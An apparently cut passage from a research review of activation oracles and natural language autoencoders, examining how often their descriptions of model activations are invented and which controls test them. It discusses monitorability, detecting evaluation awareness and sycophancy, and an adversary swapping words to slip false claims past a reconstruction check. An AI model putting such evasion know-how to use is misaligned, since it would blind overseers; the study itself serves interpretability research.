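| Invented names and details | 0% | 0% |

The explainer apparently reached 72% by guessing from the names. When the name no longer predicted the country (second row), its accuracy fell almost to zero. Its answers for the shuffled model also matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the model had learned.

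In a further experiment, Li and colleagues reversed the roles by teaching the explainer a set of invented facts and giving it activations from a model that had never been taught them. If the explainer had used only information in the activations, it should have scored zero. It scored between 12% and 45%, averaging 27%, which was no worse than the 24% it reached when both models had been taught the facts. Some correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but none of the facts can have come from the other model.

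An even simpler control is to leave out the vector. Some Qwen models contain information about events such as the Tiananmen Square protests but refuse to discuss them or give false answers. The researchers who tested the published AOs hoped to recover this information from the activations. But the AO sometimes revealed more without any activations than with them. It was a fine-tuned copy of the same model, so it already contained the information, and the fine-tuning seems to have weakened the censorship.

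Karvonen and colleagues answer part of this criticism. As described earlier, their AOs named details from shuffled biographies more often than untrained patching did, and stereotypes about names can't explain that. They also suspect the activations held little of the information. Their fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly, but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. For Llama and Qwen, the AOs did better on the yes-or-no questions than the fine-tuned models did. So an explainer isn't always limited to information already stored in its own weights, but the reason for the better result is uncertain because the models and training data differed from those of Li and colleagues in several ways.

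Bazzani and Mossing provide different evidence that descriptions can add information. They chose texts that do not state the author's age or native language, or when a book was written. They asked Qwen3-8B for these facts in 32 wordings, giving it either the text or an NLA's descriptions of a few activations from the text. For almost every wording, it did better with the descriptions. This fits Li and colleagues' definition of privileged information as information available from a model's internals but not by prompting it. But a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone than Qwen3-8B did with either the text or the descriptions. The text therefore contained enough to infer the facts, and the NLA may have inferred some of them from whatever text it recovered.

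### When the vector holds part of the answer

The most common case may be a vector that narrows the answer down but doesn't settle it. For text about Korean historical records, the NLA for Opus 4.6 mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the text did not refer to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA's claims about themes were true more often than those about specific details, and that most of the false details were at least related to the text. Bayes' rule would predict this if the activation identified the subject and the explainer filled in a plausible example. A reader can't tell from the wording which parts came from the activation and which the explainer filled in.

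An explainer that answers questions can also base its guesses on the question. If someone asks an AO whether the model represents the user as Russian, the question supplies a plausible answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the same claim is stronger evidence when an NLA produces it without a prompt. They also found that small changes to a question's wording shifted their AOs' scores by about 10%. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one AO invented an unrelated explanation about making brand names memorable.

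It is often hard to tell whether the explainer missed the answer or the activations never contained it. Researchers tested whether the published AOs could detect when a model had changed its answer to match the user's stated preference. The AO reached an AUC of 0.60, where AUC is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, and 0.5 is guessing. It reached 0.55 when predicting which of two answers the model was about to give. A simple classifier detected the influence of the user's preference from the same activations with an AUC of 0.77, which suggests that the AO missed something. But the researchers tested the classifier on its own training examples, so its true performance is probably lower.

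Bazzani and Mossing suspect that some answers are missing from the activation. They trained NLAs to show whether a misleading hint had caused a model's mistake, but performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. Whether the hint caused the mistake depends on what the model would have answered without it, and an activation computed with the hint present may contain little information about that.

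### Training explainers to guess less

Bauer and colleagues found that better questions and a stronger injection reduced false claims by AOs, though the new AOs still hallucinate often. To reduce false claims by NLAs, Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly. A judge model read the source text and four possible continuations, then scored each description from 1 to 9. Adding this score to the reward for the last 50 training steps made the checkable claims substantially more accurate.

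An NLA trained with a penalty for false claims throughout mostly learned to be vague. One source text described a Korean language program's event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The standard NLA placed the event at UC Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The NLA with the penalty called it an academic event "involving Korean language or cultural participation", which is safer but could describe thousands of texts. The shorter treatment largely avoided this, with a vagueness score of 3.2 before it and 3.6 after.

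The judge can only check claims against the text. Its instructions were to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, so the reward doesn't directly discourage false ones. The treatment also made the NLA somewhat less likely to name concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations, possibly because the reward favors agreement with the text, which doesn't contain the injected concept. For a random direction, the judge would have no text to check claims against.

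Blasi Núñez and colleagues tried to discourage default answers with a penalty. While training their NLA on differences between models, they reduced its reward whenever it named the secret word of another model in the training set. The penalty did not improve its results on the validation models.

### Directions that explainers do detect

Experiments with injected directions are the best evidence that explainers do more than guess. Bazzani and Mossing computed contrast directions for 58 concepts and added them to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12 while it processed unrelated educational texts. They then gave activations from the steered model to their NLAs, which got better at naming the injected concepts for most of their training. The texts didn't contain these concepts, and no single default answer could match all 58.

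Other explainers detected injections that had little visible effect. At a low strength, the pirate direction left the model's writing almost unchanged. The AO detected the change from the activations, but a language model that read only the writing found nothing unusual. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 toward or away from the belief that it was being tested. In all six evaluations that they steered in both directions, the NLA's descriptions mentioned testing more often when they steered toward the belief and less often when they steered away from it, even when the model's output never mentioned testing.

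In each of these experiments, the researchers added the direction to a real activation, so the explainer received a familiar kind of input with something added. We can't tell from the results how well an explainer would describe the same direction alone. Injecting random directions at the same strength would be a useful control for how often an explainer names a new concept when the added direction has no particular meaning.

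## Does accurate reconstruction show that a description is true?

Every NLA description comes with a built-in test, because anyone can measure how close its reconstruction is to the original activation. It is tempting to take a close match as a sign that the text is true. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. The reconstructor sees only the description, so it can rebuild a particular activation only if the description carries information about it.
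2. The reconstructor is a language model, so it gets this information from the ordinary meaning of the words.
3. A false claim would suggest a different activation and make the reconstruction worse.
4. Training therefore removes false claims, and a description that reconstructs well is mostly true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not accept that accurate reconstruction shows a description is true. They advise users to read descriptions for themes and to confirm anything important by other means. For the open NLAs that researchers have checked, accurate reconstruction clearly does not show that a description is true, even though the descriptions carry a lot of information.

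### Informative descriptions, unsupported claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four released NLAs for open models. A judge model received only a description and answered questions about the source text, such as its topic, its tense or whether it contained a certain name. It also picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. In a separate step, the judge received both the description and the source text, split the description into claims, and marked those that the text contradicted or did not support. It skipped predictions about later text and claims about the model's hidden computation.

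| Model | Questions answered correctly | True continuation chosen | Claims without support in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

In one of their examples, a description is useful but mostly wrong. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description gives the real name first as Kristopher Ellis and later as Tracy Ellzell. A reader would learn that the text reveals someone's real name, but would get the name wrong.

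Knowing the topic might be enough to answer many of the questions in the table. Lek and colleagues therefore paired each text with a similar one and wrote a question that the two texts answer differently. Without a description, the judge gave the correct answer a probability of 50%. The typical probability was 60–67% with descriptions from NLAs after only the warm start, and 68–82% with descriptions from late in training. So the descriptions contain specific information, and further training adds to it.

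The reconstructor also seems to rely mostly on what the words ordinarily mean. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a test in which an outside model reworded descriptions without changing their meaning. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as switching to a description of a different activation did. This agrees with the earlier paraphrasing tests. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports exceptions in small models trained on artificial stories and marketplace listings. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false wording that a separately trained reconstructor could make little use of.

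### Starting from false descriptions

If false claims made reconstruction worse, they should become rarer as training improves the FVE. In the Claude NLAs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. A measure that combines unsupported claims with writing faults correlated with FVE at between 0.78 and 0.96. This is the opposite of what we would expect if false claims made reconstruction worse, but it doesn't show that better reconstruction causes false claims, because both could be rising with the length of training.

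The initialization experiment mentioned earlier is a more direct test. Researchers warm-started one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on Claude's normal summaries. They warm-started another on false descriptions, which Claude produced by working out the important features of each text and then writing something related but untrue. They then trained both NLAs with the usual reconstruction reward and had a judge model check the NLAs' claims against 1,000 new texts.

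| | Normal summaries | False summaries |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs ended up reconstructing activations almost equally well, though one made plausible claims about eleven times as often as the other. An NLA can therefore reach an FVE of 0.68 even when nearly all its claims are false. Reconstruction training also made the normal NLA less accurate than it had been after the warm start. The experiment used one fairly small model and about a fifth of the usual training data, so larger models may behave differently. But the 7.6% is in line with the count in the first table, where the source text supported 7.4% of the released Qwen NLA's claims.

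Reconstruction training does remove some kinds of text. In another version of the experiment, Claude ended every summary by saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to do the same, but reinforcement learning eliminated the sentence within 100 steps, about 12% of the training. When Claude instead included a love of Carthage in each summary, mentions of it fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200.

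This probably happened because descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and praise for Carthage used up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false claim can remain in the descriptions if it varies with the activation, as in the earlier example where descriptions of soup came to stand for Korean court history.

### The last paragraph does most of the work

The false summaries still contained some accurate details. Claude's instructions for the warm start require the last paragraph to describe the very end of the text, and Claude almost always quoted the final word or fragment correctly, even when told to make every statement false. One source text advertised a workshop on Latin American textile art and broke off after the word "wheat". Claude's summary placed the craft's origin in Portuguese fishing villages and invented a list of materials, but it gave the last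 word as "wheat".

This may explain most of the reconstruction score. In earlier work, removing the last paragraph from a description ruined the reconstruction, while removing all the others made little difference. The initialization experiment also included an NLA trained on only the last paragraph of each normal summary. It reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 steps, compared with 0.70 after 780 steps for full descriptions.

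Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the source text and no description. It reached an FVE of 0.64, so the last few words account for much of the variance in these activations. A description that conveys those words can score well even if it is wrong about who wrote the text, what it is for and what came before.

Another possible explanation, the researchers suggest, is that false claims differ from text to text in ways the reconstructor can learn to decode. Both explanations could be true. The single-paragraph result shows that the last paragraph can be enough for reconstruction, but not that the reconstructor doesn't use the others.

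### What does one false claim cost?

A more precise test is to change one claim in a description and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* does this with a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 chat conversations. It compares each original description with an alternative, and the original wins if its reconstruction is closer to the real activation. The original won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other activations. Against copies with one claim changed, it won 60.2% of the time (95% interval 47% to 73%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

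Edits that changed a description's meaning, such as changing only the word "trademark" to "copyright", increased the angle between the reconstruction and the activation by an average of 0.06 degrees, compared with about 24 degrees for a description of a different conversation. Light paraphrases that kept every claim increased the angle by 1.78 degrees, so harmless rewording worsened the score more than a change of meaning did.

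Geometry explains why the effect is so small. The original reconstructions already miss the activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, at nearly a right angle to the existing error. If we treat these angles as the sides of a flat right triangle, the new error is

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees.

In a space of thousands of dimensions, most small changes will be nearly perpendicular to any given error, so the distance hardly registers them.

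The 60.2% is an imperfect measure of whether reconstruction detects falsehood, because the test checks that the new content is absent from the conversation but not that the NLA's original description is true. If most of this NLA's claims are unsupported, many of the comparisons were between two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth would have no reason to prefer the original. A fairer test would change only claims that the conversation supports.

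Dingeto ran a larger test on a released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, replacing 1,517 specific claims one at a time with incompatible alternatives. The score in this test is 0 for a reconstruction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one, and the original descriptions averaged 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 in only 2.1% of cases, and by more than 0.02 in 4.2%.

Dingeto treats these figures as lower bounds, because the method often misses information that the text does convey. In a control where a topic was known to be in the activation, the method detected it only 28% of the time. One reason may be redundancy. If five phrases in a description all suggest Korean history, changing one will have little effect on the reconstruction, though the reconstructor may use all five. Consistent with this, the score collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words but not when the description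 was paraphrased. The reconstruction depends on the general subject the words convey together, and hardly at all on most individual facts.

Many of those facts may not be in the activation. Linear classifiers trained on the activations recovered specific facts only about a third as well as they recovered the general subject. If the facts are missing, the verbalizer has to invent any specifics it gives, and the reconstruction score does little to penalize invented details.

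### Themes are more reliable than details

The best evidence in favor of NLA text comes from the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from its descriptions and judge them against the source texts. The researchers behind the initialization experiment give the rates as follows:

| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
|---|---|---|
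| Theme | The text concerns records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Entity | The text names a Korean figure called Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24% |

This NLA is much more accurate than the small Qwen one, although its FVE is lower, at 0.61. FVE depends on how each model's activations vary, so comparing it between models has limited value. But the example does show that the NLA with the higher FVE isn't always the more truthful one.

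Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim about the final token's activation appeared at earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Recurrence is therefore useful for judging NLA output, but a claim can also recur because it is a default answer, like the word "book" in the Taboo experiments. A recurring claim is better evidence if it doesn't recur for unrelated texts.

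When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This gives some support to the idea that reconstruction favors accuracy, but the trend was noisy, and they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims.

Deleting false claims related to the text harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim's wording is to the right region of activation space, and that true claims help more only because they tend to be closest. Naming a Korean chronicle that the text never mentions would then help because it still points toward Korean history. The results fit this interpretation well. It would also explain why themes are more accurate than details, since a wrong theme moves the reconstruction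 much further than a wrong detail does.

### The reward depends only on an average

A short proof by Lek and colleagues makes clear what the reconstruction reward can detect. Let h be an activation and u its reconstruction, both of length 1. The squared error is

‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2 h·u.

The verbalizer may write the same text z for many different activations. Let μ be the average of those activations, weighted by how often each leads to z. The reconstructor has to give the same u for all of them, so its average error is 2 − 2 μ·u. This is smallest when u points in the same direction as μ, which gives

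smallest average error = 2 − 2‖μ‖.

Even with a perfect reconstructor, the reward therefore depends only on the average of the activations that produce the same text. Suppose four equally likely activations lie in a plane, pointing right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1).

| Description | Activations that remain possible | Average | Smallest average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All four | (0, 0) | 2 |
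| "Horizontal" | Right and left | (0, 0) | 2 |
| "Right or up" | Right and up | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.59 |

Lek and colleagues compare the first two rows. "Horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities, but it scores no higher than an empty description, while "right or up" also rules out half and scores much higher. Real activations share a large constant part and rarely come in exact opposites, so the effect is probably less extreme in a real model.

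The example shows that true information can have no effect on the reward. The same formula shows that false information can go unpenalized, because μ is the average over activations for which the verbalizer *writes* the text, whether or not the text is true of them. Suppose an activation indicates that a passage is about a Korean king but not which one. The verbalizer could write "a Korean king" or guess a name. If it guesses at random, passages about many different kings will lead to the name "Jungjong", and the reconstructor will learn to treat that name as meaning "a Korean king". Both wordings then earn the same reward, although the name is usually wrong.

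The warm start may make the verbalizer more likely to give the name. The instructions for Claude's summaries suggest including specific examples from the text, which Claude can do accurately because it has the text. The verbalizer learns the same style but has only the activation.

### What Flow-NLA changes

Lek and colleagues designed a new reward that depends on more than the average. Their system, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and trains it to predict the noise. The verbalizer's reward increases with how much its description improves these predictions, summed over many noise levels.

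In the four-direction example, suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 along each axis has moved it to (0.55, 0.5), which is about as close to up as to right. With no description, the best estimate of the original is about (0.48, 0.41), with a squared error of 0.44. The description "horizontal" rules out up, so the best estimate becomes (0.91, 0) and the error falls to 0.01. The true description now earns a reward. Over all noise levels, its advantage is about one bit, the information in a statement that halves the possibilities.

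Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three models.

| Model | Questions answered correctly, ordinary NLA | Questions answered correctly, Flow-NLA | Unsupported claims, ordinary NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.7% | 80.3% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.2% | 83.8% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA made clearly fewer unsupported claims, and its descriptions had fewer writing faults and were about as useful for answering questions. Still, well over half of its claims lacked support. The new reward mainly prevented the rise in unsupported claims that ordinary training causes, and did little to remove those already present after the warm start.

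It isn't clear why the new reward has this effect. The theory explains why Flow-NLA rewards information that the ordinary reward misses, but not why it should discourage invented details. In the example of the Korean king, a noisy copy of the activation wouldn't help, because "Jungjong" and "a Korean king" would still stand for the same set of activations. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA may still reward unsupported wording. They also caution that differences in how they ran the models make it less certain that the new reward caused the improvement.

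### Getting truth from outside the loop

Other methods add a source of truth that doesn't depend on reconstruction, such as the factuality reward described earlier, which Bazzani and Mossing added for the last 50 training steps. This brief direct supervision made the descriptions more factual, which 500 steps of reconstruction training had not done. They set the reward's weight so that it accounted for about half of the variation in the total reward, and most of their other tests showed no meaningful decline.

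Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depends on, but this mainly changed how it structured its sentences. Dingeto succeeded by instead changing how the model that the NLA describes is trained. Linear classifiers are added during training to read chosen facts from the model's activations, so the model learns to keep those facts easy to read. In the artificial settings, new NLAs then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time. In Pythia 160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, 44–46% of the words that the NLA said were in the text were actually there, compared with about 6% without the extra training.

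The remaining errors in Pythia were easier to catch, because a newly trained classifier could check the NLA's claims against the activation. It ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.96, up from 0.82. Dingeto also simulated an adversary who replaces a true word with the false one that least reduces the reconstruction score. This avoided about 87% of the usual penalty for a false word. The classifier still detected the false words with an AUC of 0.95, but without the extra training it did no better than chance.

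Neither approach solves the problem for an unlisted direction. A factuality judge needs a source text, and Dingeto's method protects only facts that someone chose before training. The classifier had no advantage for words that were not on the list. Applying the method to a finished model also requires further training.

### When there is no source text

All the error rates above compare descriptions with the source text, which is only a proxy for what the activation contains. This can make the error rates too low. An activation may no longer contain a detail from early in the text, and if the verbalizer guesses that detail correctly, the judge will count the claim as supported even though it isn't true of the activation.

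The comparison can also be too harsh, because models represent things that the text doesn't state. In the language-switching transcripts, the Opus 4.6 NLA described a user who wrote in English as a Russian speaker. A judge with only the prompt would have found little or no support for that description. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later found training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English and the response had not. This would explain why the model had learned to detect signs of a user's native language, and makes the NLA's description much more credible.

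Claims about what an activation *does* are harder still to check. Šekrst and Geld imagine that two descriptions, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State", reconstruct the activation at the intermediate step of the Dallas question equally well. Both refer to Texas, but only the first explains how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. The deletion test covered only claims about the input text, so it can't check claims like this. Šekrst and Geld propose that NLA descriptions list claims about an activation's role separately and mark them as hypotheses until someone has tested them. They would also report the error rate for checkable claims and treat it as a lower bound on the error rate for the rest. This is a sensible precaution, though nobody has shown that the uncheckable claims are less accurate.

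A direction outside the dictionary has no source text, so we can't report an error rate for it. We can still measure how well an NLA reconstructs the direction. If the direction is meaningful, a close match would show that the text identifies it. That is useful, but the individual claims in the text could still be false. A short text can't specify a random direction precisely enough to produce even a close match.

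The advice to trust recurring claims is also hard to apply to a direction, which has no neighboring tokens. One could sample several descriptions of the same vector, but a default answer would recur in those too. The last paragraph of a description, which contributes most to reconstruction, describes a final token, and a bare direction doesn't have one. The NLA has to make one up, as Gemma's did when it received bare SAE directions and repeatedly described text ending in "e.g."

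## How can the description of a single direction be tested?

Even without a label or source text, we can check whether a description of a direction predicts which texts have high projections on it or what steering with it does. We can also measure the explainer's confidence, which takes less work but gives weaker evidence.

### Predicting projections on new text

The first test uses passages that were not used to write the description. We run the model on them and compute each passage's projection on the direction. A judge model then reads the description and two passages, one with a high projection and one with a low projection, and predicts which has the higher projection. This is similar to detection scoring, except that the judge chooses between two passages instead of answering yes or no.

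With a worthless description, each choice is like a coin toss. A series of 20 choices has 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely outcomes, and the number with 15 or more correct is

15,504 + 4,845 + 1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1 = 21,700.

The chance of getting at least 15 right by luck is therefore 2.1%, and about 21 of 1,000 worthless descriptions would pass.

That is a serious problem if good descriptions are rare. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 descriptions are good enough for the judge to choose correctly 80% of the time, and the other 980 are worthless. About 16 of the good ones would pass, along with about 20 of the worthless ones, so more than half of those that passed would be worthless. Requiring 18 correct choices out of 20 would exclude nearly all the worthless descriptions, but also about 79% of the good ones. Having the judge make more choices for each description works much better.

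| Judge's accuracy with the description | Chance of 15 or more out of 20 | Chance of 66 or more out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 2.1% | 0.09% |
| 65% | 25% | 46% |
| 80% | 80% | Over 99.9% |

The pairs of passages should cover the whole range of projections, and some pairs should match two passages on the same topic, because a label that fits the texts with the highest projections can fail on all the others.

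If the property is rare, even a large collection of text may contain few suitable passages. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoided this problem by having a language model write the test texts. The model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature, according to its description, and five that should not. The description passed if the first five had the higher average activation. For an arbitrary direction, a worthless description would pass one such comparison about half the time, so one would have to repeat it with many sets of sentences.

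### What should the score be compared with?

A judge can score above 50% without learning anything specific from the description. For example, it might favor longer passages, which might tend to have higher projections. A description of a random direction can also be true by accident. A test therefore needs three controls.

| Control | What a clearly better score rules out |
|---|---|
| Descriptions swapped between directions | The description is so general that it fits most directions, or the judge is relying on cues in the passages |
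| Isotropic random directions with their own descriptions | The same procedure finds an equally good description for any direction |
| Covariance-matched random directions with their own descriptions | The direction is easy to describe only because it lies along axes on which activations vary a lot |

Replacing a direction's description with those of other directions tests how much a judge's accuracy depends on the description. If the judge is right 68% of the time with the direction's own description and 61% of the time with the others, only 7 percentage points depend on having the right one. Swapping descriptions between similar directions, as McCann proposed for SAE features, is a stricter test.

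The average score for swapped descriptions can be misleading. In the toy space with variances of 16, 1 and 1, the first axis accounts for 89% of the variance of the projections on (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). A description of that axis would also predict the projections on most other directions, but with the wrong sign for half of them. The swapped scores would then average about 50% even though most of the descriptions were informative. To detect this, we should look at how far each swapped score is from 50%.

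The two random controls test whether the direction is special. They are needed because even a random direction can partly separate prompts that have a property from prompts that don't. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) tested this on 11 tasks, using only the prompts' projections on a random direction. A classifier was right 66–68% of the time on average across layers, where guessing would give about 50%. At the best layer for each task it was right 85–96% of the time, although choosing the best of many layers inflates that figure. Directions learned to separate the prompts reached 93–97% on average.

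If a judge using a description of a random direction were right 67% of the time, the description would pass the 15-out-of-20 test about 31% of the time. An explainer might do even better, because it can choose which property to describe, whereas these researchers fixed the properties in advance.

A true description of a random direction would also beat swapped descriptions, so a comparison with swapped descriptions can't replace one with random directions.

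### Predicting what steering does

Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored descriptions against a feature's effect on the output. They steered a model with the feature and, separately, with each of two other randomly chosen features. A judge then read the description and the three sets of texts, and picked the set that matched the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

For SAE features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the right set 49.2% of the time using descriptions based on the top texts, and 56.5% of the time using descriptions based on the tokens that a feature promotes most. The researchers found these tokens by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that turns the model's last activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary. If the judge recognized some features and guessed on the rest, it recognized about 24% with the first kind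 of description and 35% with the second. The second method needs only the vector, so it also works for directions outside a dictionary.

The top texts can miss part of what a feature does. For example, one feature was active on sentences about business competition, but steering with it promoted the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features for which both descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13.

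Paulo and colleagues turned the same idea into a continuous *intervention score*. A scoring model reads text that the model wrote with or without steering, and calculates how likely the description is in each case:

score = average of [ln P(description | steered text) − ln P(description | unsteered text)]

If steering makes the description four times as likely, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. Steering must be equally strong for every direction compared, because a direction steered so strongly that the model repeated one word would be very easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues matched strengths by applying *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, to the model's next-token predictions.

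In Gemma 2 9B, features from a trained SAE scored higher than features from a randomly initialized one, and higher than the same features with randomly assigned descriptions. The scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. For instance, one feature made the model write about reputation, but the texts that activated it had no simple description, so a test on texts alone would have classed it as uninterpretable.

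A single choice among three sets is weak evidence about any one description. If we repeated the test with eight different groups of prompts, a worthless description would lead to six or more correct choices by luck only 2.0% of the time. About 0.4 in 1,000 worthless descriptions would then pass both this test and the 15-out-of-20 test on texts, if the two tests' errors are independent. A vague description that appeals to the judge might pass both, so the steering test needs swapped descriptions too.

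### How strongly do random directions steer?

Steering in any direction disturbs the model, and the disturbance may resemble the predicted effect by chance. How often this happens varies a lot between studies. In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random vectors left a score for the use of analogies in Gemma 2 9B unchanged at about 3.22, while a vector for analogies raised it to 3.94. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested vectors for seven behaviors in four models and found that these vectors had substantially larger effects than several kinds of random control.

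In other experiments, random directions also had an effect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports that a single random direction shifted the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. In *GEMS* (2026), random vectors raised the probability of a chosen group of words in 10% to 76% of cases, depending on the vector and the condition. The average was 48%, compared with 77% for the real vectors. A researcher who tried only one random vector might have concluded that the real vectors did nothing special, or that random vectors had the opposite effect.

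In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) ran a much larger comparison using a contrast direction that makes Qwen3-14B less likely to agree with a user's mistakes. They adjusted the strength of each direction until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. This is fairer than matching the vectors' lengths, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. The contrast direction had an effect of 4.23 on their scale.

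| Random directions (320 of each kind) | Effect exceeded by the top 5% | Share of the real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 56% |
| Within the eight axes of greatest variance | 3.84 | 91% |
| Same pairs of prompts, with some differences reversed at random | 4.12 | 97% |

The isotropic directions had an average effect of 1.12, or 26.5% of the real vector's effect. An isotropic direction is as likely to occur as its reverse, so effects that changed sign with the direction would average out to zero. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from disturbing the model in any direction. Steering with the reverse of the real vector gave −3.90, which shows that the real vector's effect did depend on its direction. Testing both signs checks for this dependence with little extra compute.

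The last row of the table needs a different interpretation because many of its directions were similar to the real one. A quarter had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with it, so they were not meaningless. Across all three groups, directions with a cosine similarity of around 0.3 had 73% of the real vector's effect on average. These results come from one behavior and one layer of one model, but if they are typical, steering can show that a description fits the effect, not whether it describes this direction or another that overlaps with it.

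The second row of the table suggests that isotropic directions are too easy a control. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) reached the same conclusion earlier in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, where they moved activations in various directions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Every group of SAE features they tested had a greater effect than isotropic directions. Some groups had a greater effect than covariance-matched directions and others a smaller one, depending on the type of SAE and how many features it used at a time.

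The strength of steering must also be set without looking at the result. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* reports that, at a fixed strength, random directions averaged 23–36% accuracy across four models, compared with 51–74% for learned directions. When a small component was trained to choose the strength for each token and layer, random directions reached 47–72%. In Qwen2.5-7B, they did better than the learned directions had at a fixed strength. Almost any direction may therefore appear to steer toward a description if the strength can be tuned freely enough. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) proposes setting the strength as a fixed fraction of the activation's length, which at least makes models of different sizes comparable.

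### Steering with an edited description

NLAs allow another kind of steering test, because the reconstructor can turn any text into a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed a description, reconstructed both versions, and steered Claude Opus 4.6 with the difference:

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model was planning its rhyme. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". When they applied the edit strongly enough, the model stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the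 edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently changed the rhyme of Claude Haiku 3.5, whose NLA was trained at the layer where earlier researchers had located the planning.

The edited text contains the word "mouse", so the vector may just have made that word more likely. The reward experiment mentioned earlier, in which the edit had more effect than a random vector, avoids this problem because the edit did not name the answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" made odd answers more common. However, the model's original behavior depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

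Šekrst and Geld object that the difference vector carries the content of the edit. The model may respond to it much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The experiment would then show that the edited content affects the model's choice, but not that the state was a belief about rewards, as originally described.

Two further controls would help settle this. The first is to make the same edit in a description of an unrelated activation and steer with the result. If that worked equally well, the effect would depend on the reconstructor's understanding of "reward" and "penalty", and the original description would add nothing. The second is to edit a claim known to be false. If that steered the model just as well, successful steering would not be evidence that a claim was true.

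### Can an explainer tell when it is right?

The explainer's confidence would be a convenient substitute for these tests. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways of measuring it on four AOs with 8 to 27 billion parameters. The AOs had to name the secret word in Taboo models, with 20 possible words and 6,000 samples per AO. The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones (AUC, where 0.5 is chance) and the average gap between confidence and accuracy (calibration error).

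| Source of the confidence | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
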